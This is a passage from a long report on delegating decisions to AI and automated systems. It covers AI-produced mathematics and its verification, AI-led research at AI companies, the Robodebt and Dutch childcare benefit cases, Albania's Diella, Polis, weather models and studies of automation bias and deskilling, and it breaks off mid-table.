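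Much of the October release had no such proof. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside survey of 38 of the groups of results, labelled 19 as having their main result in Lean, but its author had not fully checked the labels. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported a similar figure from a company representative, who said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

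Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, revised 14 more. Nobody could have read most of the collection in a day, so the three withdrawals may understate the number of serious errors. Lean can catch sign errors that break an argument.

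On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about the space a thin needle needs to turn round, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи* (2026) reported that both were in Lean a day after the model found them, and that three named computer scientists from outside the company would lead the checking of the disproof. The third result, on the theory behind much of particle physics, runs to 1,147 pages. OpenAI has withheld it while five physicists decide what to do with it, so other mathematicians can't check it until it is released.

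### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians want a proof to show that a theorem is true, but they also want to understand why it is true and to use the idea elsewhere. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the October results. The colleague thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

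Some measurements support the complaint. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared Lean code from 96 of OpenAI's projects with mathlib, the main library of human-written mathematics in Lean. A proof gets shorter if its writer proves each repeated piece once and then reuses it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 per cent of this possible shortening, and mathlib's achieved 73 per cent. Without their intermediate claims, 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs would have been smaller, compared with 13 per cent of mathlib's. Volunteers have polished mathlib for years, which may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's proofs were longer mainly because they used more automated steps, which is less worrying than if they had been longer because they were muddled.

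These objections have led mathematicians to ask who should decide what happens to open problems. In September, 27 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, signed an open letter. According to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite*, they were worried about AI companies using open problems to measure their models. A good problem can give a research group ideas for decades, and students learn by working on it. If a company solves it in an afternoon, mathematicians get the answer but may miss some of the ideas they would have had while working on it.

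OpenAI then approached several leading mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its members are unpaid, and AGMAI states that it has no power to make decisions at any company. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026) restates the norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument and have verified it themselves. It gives advice on how to publish AI results, but it also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

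A week later, OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts. It said it had drawn on the group's recommendations about how to release results, and it promised money for workshops where people could study them. But it also wrote that continuing to evaluate its internal models on mathematics was important. The advisers had influenced how OpenAI released its results, but not its decision to keep solving problems in private. Scientists outside the company have some oversight because they can check the proofs it publishes, but they have little say in which problems it tries next.

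Later that month, 32 mathematicians at a Harvard summit accepted that the profession would have to change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, more support for young researchers, and partnerships with industry in which people shape the direction of the subject. Departments can act on its advice about hiring and reviewing, but it is harder to persuade a company that owns the strongest model to leave a problem alone.

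### An enzyme with two histories

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so checking a claim about an enzyme, a molecule that speeds up chemical reactions in living things, requires laboratory work. It can also be hard to establish afterwards who contributed what.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). But a research group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

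Both accounts could be partly true, since "helped to discover" covers anything from suggesting the idea to analysing data that others had spent years collecting. But they imply different divisions of labour. If the group had already identified the system and brought its findings to the model, then people chose the problem and made much of the discovery, and the case is at most collaboration. An outsider would need dated laboratory records and the full conversations with Claude to establish who did what. Experiments confirming the enzyme's function wouldn't help, because their results would be the same whoever had the idea.

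The Navier–Stokes proof led to a similar dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on the problem, and they alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it. The pair also had a result on the related Euler equations, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on open-source language models, describes it as an AI-assisted proof with a version in Lean. Lean can confirm that such a proof is correct, but it can't show where the ideas came from. Collaboration with an AI system depends on sharing unfinished work, which researchers may become less willing to do if they fear losing credit.

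### AI research at the AI companies

The companies also use AI to develop AI, and they have begun to publish measures of how much of the work it does. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of its own research and development. The company counts Claude as leading work that reaches a level it calls AL4, where people still supervise. The share of such work rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People have not formally handed over their authority even in this quarter of the work, but how much they use it depends on whether they argue over the plan or only glance at the outcome.

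Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings. A lenient rater would inflate the figure, but the low share in February limits how lenient the rater can have been. If it had wrongly credited Claude with even 5 per cent of the work that people led, the February figure could not have been below 1 per cent. This reasoning holds only if the same model, with the same instructions, rated both months. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which would be more convincing if an outside rater confirmed it on a sample of the same records.

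An earlier report from Anthropic, in June, described what was holding the work up. Claude was writing so much code that people's capacity to review it had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a machine speeds up a fraction p of a job by a factor s, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

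1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a change to a program takes eight days to write and two to review. If a model writes it 20 times as fast, the writing takes 0.4 days and the whole job takes 2.4 days instead of 10, which is about four times as fast. Review now takes five-sixths of the time. An even faster model would save less than half a day, so there is more pressure to cut the review.

People may also be losing their lead in deciding what to do next. According to gentic.news's summary of the June report, the best model chose a better next step in a research session than researchers did 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. These were steps within projects that people had already started. Anthropic still regarded deciding which problems matter, and when to give up on an approach, as the human advantage "for now".

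On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so it doesn't show how often people intervened and the task still failed. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

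*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test run outside the AI companies. The researchers gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results. The people who had written the original papers judged the agents' versions and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

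Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have since succeeded both of those tested. The judges had also spent months on their own approach and may have been hard to please, though they knew the questions better than anyone else. The test is valuable because it showed that the agents could build and run the experiments, which a computer can largely confirm, but fell short on producing research that experts would accept. A company that measures only completed tasks could easily miss that difference.

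### Where checking is cheap

Across these fields, AI seems to get the most freedom where people can check its results quickly and at little expense. Such checking makes even an unreliable model useful. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in every ten attempts, but cannot identify which attempt is right. If software can check each proof for a dollar, finding a correct one costs ten dollars, and the nine failures do no harm. If each check takes a specialist two weeks, finding a correct proof takes 20 weeks of reading, and she might as well work on the problem herself.

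Easy checking also helps developers improve models. They can train a model by giving it huge numbers of problems and rewarding the answers that pass, much as chess programs learn from the results of their own games. So models often improve fastest in the fields where delegation is safest, which makes it hard to tell how much of the shift in mathematics came from trust in the checks and how much from the models' ability.

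If this pattern holds, the tasks people keep longest will be choosing problems and judging what results are worth. Neither can be checked automatically, as a kernel checks a proof. Even Epoch AI, whose business is measuring AI, asked mathematicians for their opinions to rank the significance of the problems in its open-problem collection, which *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes.

But machines may still be able to do some tasks that are hard to check. Zheng and colleagues cite two relevant papers in their analysis of AI systems for science. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* explores whether a model can learn what matters from signals such as citations. *HybridQuestion* found that AI and experts agreed more about established breakthroughs than about questions for future research. A model that learns from citations will learn what scientists have admired so far, which may be a poor guide to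 the importance of a neglected disease or an unfashionable theory. Scientists have the same weakness, but their biases vary, whereas thousands of laboratories might use one model and share its biases.

The October release also doesn't fit the simplest version of the pattern well, because OpenAI delegated the search for hundreds of proofs and published about half of the results before anyone had fully checked them. Checking took a lot of work, but the harm from skipping it fell mostly on other people, as with the two engineers' shared database. People can therefore delegate a great deal without an easy way to verify the results if they don't bear the consequences of mistakes. In mathematics the damage is usually a few wasted months. If the upper town's council had a program set the order of priority for the river, a bad choice would hurt the lower town, and the council might never look for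 one.

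## Government decisions made with or by automated systems

A government that automates decisions about benefits has little reason to look for mistakes, because they mostly harm benefit recipients. Australia and the Netherlands both ran such systems for years while recipients complained.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia pays benefits by the fortnight and reduces them when the recipient earns money. Some recipients report too little income, by mistake or on purpose, and are overpaid. In 2015 the government began a scheme to find and recover overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how the government did this.

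A computer compared the earnings people had reported with the annual income in tax office records. An annual total doesn't show in which fortnights someone earned the money, so the scheme divided the total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. Officials called this income averaging.

Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 (the figures are invented). A woman is out of work for the first half of the year, draws the full benefit for 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Over the year she earns $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

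| | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
| Her earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | $550 | $125 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

A woman who owes nothing gets a bill for $5,525. Averaging income over a year is reliable for someone who earns the same amount throughout, but people who need benefits often move in and out of work.

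Averaging was not new, but the automated system reduced the human work involved. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and they could ask an employer for payslips before deciding anyone owed money. By late 2016 the automated system was starting about 20,000 cases a week. It prompted people to confirm or correct their income online, and if they didn't supply the missing details, it filled the gap by averaging. Staff still answered the telephones, and private debt collectors pursued the money. But nobody had to establish that a debt existed before the government demanded payment, so recipients had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips more than five years old.

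The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or around $4,000 each. Commissioner Holmes heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. She called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in a law blog, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). She also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, one of the bodies that should have caught the problem.

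Many recipients who appealed won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous first-level tribunal decisions struck down income averaging while the scheme continued. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department didn't appeal them, though an appeal would have led to a public ruling. So a persistent recipient could get a debt cancelled, but the rule that had produced it stayed in place for everyone else.

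The government stopped using averaging in November 2019, while a recipient's case was before the Federal Court. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister apologised, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. Cancelling the debts was technically easy, but it took more than four years because the people with the power to cancel them weren't receiving the bills.

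### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authorities pay parents part of the cost of childcare. They wanted to stop fraudulent and mistaken claims but couldn't examine every application closely, so they used a risk classification model. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. It learned from earlier cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

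Unlike Robodebt, this system sent the highest-scoring applications to civil servants, who looked at them and decided whether to demand more documents, stop the payments or reclaim money. The officials knew that the model had marked a family as suspicious, but they saw no explanation of the high score.

A score of this kind can be useful and still be wrong about most of the people it picks out. Suppose 200 of 10,000 families make a serious error in their applications. A model flags 140 of these families, along with a tenth of the other 9,800. Only one in eight of the 1,120 flagged families has made a serious error. An official with time to investigate can still usefully start with them, since a random search would find a serious error in only one in fifty. But if the official treats the flag as evidence of fraud, seven out of eight flagged families face accusations without having made a serious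 error.

Training a model on the results of such investigations can also reinforce its earlier risk ratings. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families each have errors in 5 per cent of their claims. If officials check 40 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, they will find about 20 errors in the first and 5 in the second. If designers train the next version of the model on these errors without correcting for the number of checks, it will rate the first group as four times as risky as the second.

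According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the real system also raised a person's score if they were on one of the tax authorities' secret blacklists. These lists recorded old suspicions of fraud, both credible and unsubstantiated, and people had no way to find out why they were listed.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reported that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused of fraud. Most had low incomes, and people from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. The model was only partly responsible. Officials chose to interpret the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its whole allowance for the year, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The model's score influenced which families were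 treated this way.

Parents could object, but it was hard to contest a suspicion that no one would explain. Amnesty found that parents had no effective remedy and that the authorities hadn't assessed the risks to human rights before using the model, as DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reported. It took journalists, members of parliament and a parliamentary inquiry to change the outcome. The government resigned in January 2021 and began compensating parents. That December, the data protection agency fined the tax administration €2.75 million, according to a press report submitted as testimony to the Maryland General Assembly. Data-driven fraud profiling continued after the resignation, and in May 2026 a commission was still urging a halt to it, as NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* reported.

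### What carries over from simple algorithms

Both systems were far simpler than current AI. Robodebt's central calculation was simple division, and the Dutch model produced a statistical score. Neither is good evidence of how accurately today's models would assess a benefit claim. A language model that could read payslips might well have spared the woman in the example her bill.

The lessons that do carry over concern how the government used the program. Australia stopped requiring staff to obtain evidence and made recipients do that work. A government could do the same with a far better program, and may still wrongly accuse more people if it checks more of them. If it checks a million people with a program that is wrong about 1 per cent of them, it wrongly accuses 10,000, whereas staff who checked 20,000 people and were wrong about 10 per cent would have wrongly accused 2,000.

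Like the Dutch officials, anyone who receives a verdict without reasons has little to check, however good the model is. Language models can produce reasons, but a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and it may make the official less inclined to look further.

Robodebt survived because the people who understood its fault couldn't stop it. Anyone could see what was wrong with averaging by working through a single example, and lawyers and tribunal members did. The case therefore only weakly supports the popular view that the main danger lies in algorithms too complicated to understand. Opening a modern system to inspection would not be enough unless someone had the authority to act on what the inspectors found.

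Complexity makes a fault harder to prove. Rotterdam used machine learning to score welfare recipients, and Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, negotiated for months before it got the model and could experiment on it. A city that rents a language model from a company may have no model to hand over. Outsiders could still send the model invented cases and compare the answers, but the company might replace it before they finished.

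### Albania's virtual minister

Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030, which requires it to reduce corruption in public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for procurement. Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where citizens request official documents. Rama promised that public tenders would be entirely free of corruption, but he also said that the government was not delegating final decisions, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026).

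The law gives Diella much less power than its title suggests. The German broadcaster DW reported that the presidential decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella as a minister and made Rama responsible for its "establishment and functioning". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the arrangement, and a majority of the Constitutional Court rejected their request in October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported the court's view that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

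The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. It described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data faster, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The official or body that holds the legal power remains responsible for anything done through it. The court also said that the state needs a clear legal basis for using AI, human oversight, and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

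Diella may help to analyse a tender, but it may not award one. The two judges in the minority wanted the court to go further. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting a program as one is more than a matter of image, as 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reported. They have a point, because a losing bidder who believes that "the minister" chose the winner may not realise that an official can be held to account. The majority's position gives that bidder a named person to challenge, at least formally.

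Diella had hardly begun the job by November 2026, so little can be said about how well it does it. It had previously worked as an assistant on e-Albania, handling more than three million interactions and 160,000 documents, according to the government's account in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. After Diella's first year, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that its role in tenders was unclear and the project was still in development. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama presents a new procurement model and says Diella is still being prepared to assist at every stage, including technical specifications and the evaluation of bids, while people will still make the decisions. Businesses would no longer have to collect paperwork for a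 bid, because the system would draw on more than 40 public registers.

Prosecutors have investigated the agency that built Diella for allegedly rigging tenders, and they placed its director and her deputy under house arrest. According to 24 Ore's summary of an inquiry by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, the suspect contracts did not include Diella's own development. The allegations still show the weakness of the promise, because the people who build a program can have relatives to favour even if the program has none.

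Rama's speech included figures that could serve as a baseline. He said that contracts awarded by direct negotiation, without prior notice, had fallen from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the last full year, and that 23 per cent of Albanian contracts in 2025 had only one bidder, against 32.3 per cent in the EU. These are the government's own figures, and the improvement was mostly the work of people, since Diella didn't exist for nearly all of that time. If the single-bidder share falls sharply once Diella is in use, that will be some evidence in its favour, though the same reform also moves purchasing to a central body, which could contribute to the fall.

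Rama also complained that one failed operation becomes a public scandal while 60,000 successful ones a year never make the news. The argument is convenient for a politician, but it is true of case reports, including those on Robodebt, because benefit systems that pay the right people do not get inquiries as large as the Australian commission's. That commission received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

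Case reports can show how an automated system failed and what would have stopped it, but they can't show how often such systems fail, or whether officials working by hand would have done less harm. Suppose governments run 100 automated systems, of which 10 fail badly, and investigators write about eight of the failures and two of the successes. The failure rate in the reports would be 80 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. But failures can also be missed. Robodebt ran for years before its failure was officially recognised, and journalists have probably never looked at some systems whose victims are poor or scattered.

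### Polis and the argument over Uber

In 2015 Uber was arranging rides in Taiwan with private drivers who had no taxi licence. Passengers liked the service, taxi drivers considered it unfair, and the government had to decide on rules. The problem had no correct answer, and the volunteers who started vTaiwan, a public consultation process, took it on.

Polis, the program described earlier, played a small part. It sorted participants by their votes on one another's statements and, unlike the Habermas Machine, wrote nothing itself. Polis treats each person's votes as a position in a space with one dimension per statement, reduces that space to a two-dimensional map, and groups people who are close together on it. In the Uber debate, this produced one group friendly to Uber and another closer to the taxi drivers.

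Later versions of Polis also rank statements by how well they do in every group. For each group, the program estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement, and then multiplies these estimates together:

C = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where p = (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 limit how much a handful of votes can affect the score. In an invented debate with 800 passengers and 200 taxi drivers, 90 per cent of passengers and 10 per cent of drivers want no new rules for Uber, which is 74 per cent of everybody. Compulsory insurance has less support overall, at 70 per cent in each group, but it ranks first because its score is about 0.49, against 0.09 for having no new rules.

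This rule gives a group of 200 as much weight as a group of 800, which protects minorities but also makes it easy for them to block what the majority supports. Someone has to decide that this is fair, as with the Habermas Machine's counting rule. It helps that the formula fits on one line and that anyone with the vote data can recalculate the result.

Once the online stage had found points of broad agreement, people did the rest. Officials, Uber and the taxi associations discussed those points at a meeting that anyone could watch online, and the transport ministry then drafted the rules. In 2016 it created a new category of taxi that didn't have to be yellow and could take bookings through an app, but drivers still needed professional licences and insurance. Uber didn't accept the new rules at first. It suspended its service in early 2017 after the government raised its fines, and came back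 two months later working with car-rental companies.

vTaiwan's supporters often mention that by 2018 it had dealt with 26 issues, of which about 80 per cent had led to government action. That sounds impressive, but there is nothing to compare it with, and ministries that were ready to act may have been the ones that brought their issues to vTaiwan. Participants chose themselves, so a statement that won support in every group on the map might still be unpopular with people who never took part. The process also had no legal force. A ministry could ignore the result, and interest faded in later years partly for that reason.

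The same weakness makes its results easy to reverse. The ministry or parliament could change the rules at any time. In 2019 the ministry tightened the rules for rental cars, and Uber then moved its drivers towards the taxi system. Elected politicians answered for each of these decisions, and no one could blame Polis for them.

### Weather models and the people who issue warnings

A weather forecast needs observations from nearly every country, and a warning saves many lives only if people act on it together. National weather services used to rely on computer models that divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of physics for each. A machine-learned model is instead trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. It then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

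Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in *Science* in 2023, beat the leading physical model on 90 per cent of 1,380 comparisons, each for a particular weather variable, altitude and number of days ahead. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies many national services, began running its own machine-learning model alongside its physical one. The centre reported that the new model was up to 20 per cent better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

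The learned models still take their starting conditions from the older system, and the centre's first operational version used a coarser grid, of about 28 kilometres compared with 9 for the physical model. They can also underestimate extremes because of how developers train many of them. Suppose a storm has an equal chance of hitting a town with winds of 120 kilometres an hour or missing it and leaving winds of 40. A model trained to minimise the average squared error will predict 80, a wind that the town won't get in either case. If the service issues warnings only when the forecast reaches 100, it won't warn the town. Newer models partly avoid this problem by producing a range of separate forecasts.

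Rare events are a related weakness. When Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data, the model failed to predict storms of that strength from what it had learned about weaker ones. This matters because, as the climate warms, some storms will have no precedent in the records.

The US weather service put its own learned models into operation in December 2025. It reported that they forecast the paths of tropical cyclones better but their strength worse. It also combined its learned and physical models in a single set of forecasts, which did better on most measures than either kind alone. The combination benefits, as mixed crowds do, from having members that make different errors, although here all the members are machines.

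Human forecasters who use AI models still decide what to tell the public. In October 2025, when tropical storm Melissa was south of Haiti, Philippe Papin, a forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center, made the unusually bold forecast that it would become a Category 4 hurricane within about a day. He noted that about 40 of 50 runs of a Google DeepMind model showed it reaching Category 5, the highest, but he wasn't ready to forecast that because the storm's path was uncertain. Melissa later struck Jamaica as a Category 5, as most of the runs had predicted. Papin was right to take the model seriously, but one storm can't show whether forecasters generally improve on these models.

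Forecasters are well placed to learn because they find out within days whether a model was right. They can also withdraw or change a warning at the next update, usually within hours. Nobody can undo an unnecessary evacuation or start one after the storm has arrived, so local authorities still have to decide how much risk justifies moving people.

### Sorting the public's answers

Governments that ask for the public's views may get more answers than officials can easily read. The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help. Its first live test, in 2025, was a Scottish consultation on how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Consult used a language model to propose themes from more than 2,000 responses to six open questions and sort each response under one or more themes.

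Scottish officials checked and refined the themes. Because this was the first use, they also went through the responses by hand and agreed with the tool in most cases, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*. The Incubator said the disagreements made a negligible difference to the ranking of the themes.

The published measure of agreement is the F1 score, which counts the labels that the tool and the reviewers share and the ones that only one of them used:

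F1 = 2 × shared/(2 × shared + tool only + reviewers only)

If reviewers attach 100 labels to a batch of letters and the tool attaches 110, of which 80 are the same, F1 is 160/(160 + 30 + 20), or 0.76, which was Consult's score in Scotland. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that in a later evaluation, using a call for views by the Independent Water Commission, the tool scored 0.79 and 0.82, and the human reviewers scored 0.74 against one another.

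The comparison with people is useful because it shows how much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of deciding what a letter is about. It doesn't show that the tool understands letters better than officials do. If reviewers see the tool's labels before choosing their own, they may accept some they wouldn't have chosen themselves, which would raise its score. The organisation that built Consult also ran the evaluation. PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) reported that the government planned to look further at accuracy and efficiency before a wider rollout. The government has since tested the tool on several other consultations.

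An F1 score also treats all labels as equally important. Suppose ten people write to say that a filler damaged their eyesight, and the tool files their letters under "general complaints". In a consultation with several thousand labels, that would lower the score by about 0.002 and leave the ranking of themes unchanged. But those ten letters may be the most important ones, because a consultation isn't a vote. An official reading 2,000 letters might also miss them out of boredom, though anyone who read even one would probably remember it.

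When a tool sorts letters to the government by theme, ministers still decide the policy, and officials can rename a theme or move a letter if they see it is in the wrong place. The people who wrote the letters can't correct the sorting unless the government shows them where the tool put their letters.

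## Whether people can oversee what they have delegated

People who delegate a task usually keep someone ready to take over. The three towns might let a program run the sluice gates and have a keeper watch it, assuming that she will notice when something goes wrong and know what to do. Engineers had reasons to doubt both assumptions long before language models existed.

### The ironies of automation

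In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the people who run automated industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a plant partly because they think operators are unreliable, yet leave operators the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operators also have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. So they get the rare, difficult cases and lose the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

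Suppose the keeper once set the gates by hand twenty times a day. She knew how long a change took to reach the lower town, and which gate stuck in cold weather. Then, after watching a program do the work for five years, she has to take over during a flood, using skills she has hardly practiced in that time. She also knows less about the state of the river that night, because she hasn't been setting the gates herself. Her successor may never have set a gate at all. Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

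People are bad at monitoring systems that rarely fail. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Rare faults are also harder to see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in simulated images of baggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. As a program becomes more reliable, people may therefore miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training operators, even if an employer bought the system to save on staff.

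This evidence suggests that a human backup provides less protection than it appears to, and that the towns shouldn't count on the keeper when they decide how reliable the program has to be. It doesn't show that automation makes things worse overall. Flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

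Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent, so even they misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

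Training may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases each, with recommendations from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors, and that group scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others. Some of this gap comes from lacking good advice on those three cases, and the rest from following bad advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much each contributed.

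The bias also appears where a mistake could be dangerous. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

People are poor judges of how they will behave, which is a reason to be careful with what they say about checking AI. In a flight-simulator study in the 1990s, every pilot who got a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked 56 people at an Italian technical university to judge an AI system's answers about seven short videos and to say, after each one, how they would use the system on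 a similar task. They said they would use it but verify the result in 59 per cent of cases, reject it in 29 per cent and delegate fully in 12 per cent. Even when they gave the highest trust rating, most said they would still verify.

The odds of choosing more delegation rose by about 22 per cent with each successive video, in a session of about 15 minutes. Chiatti and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. The earlier participants all saw the videos in the same order, so the later videos may simply have been easier.

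The bias may be weaker when people commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, as the stubborn clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data did. It is also unclear how well laboratory figures apply at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. People have more at stake at work than in an experiment, but they also have more to do and may have seen the same system be right for months.

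### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence on deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use, comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

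The study did not assign patients to the two periods at random. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower in the later period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation, a changing mix of patients or a general trend could explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, though they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a difference. The endoscopists also knew when the AI was off, so they may have searched less carefully on those days rather than lost skill.

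In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a milder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists who can rely on the AI to spot growths may focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall, and this is harmful only if they lose the skills they need when the AI is missing or misleading. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and asked for rigorous trials.

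*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which is a rougher measure than counting adenomas.

| Examinations without AI | Found a growth before AI | Found a growth later |
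|---|---|---|
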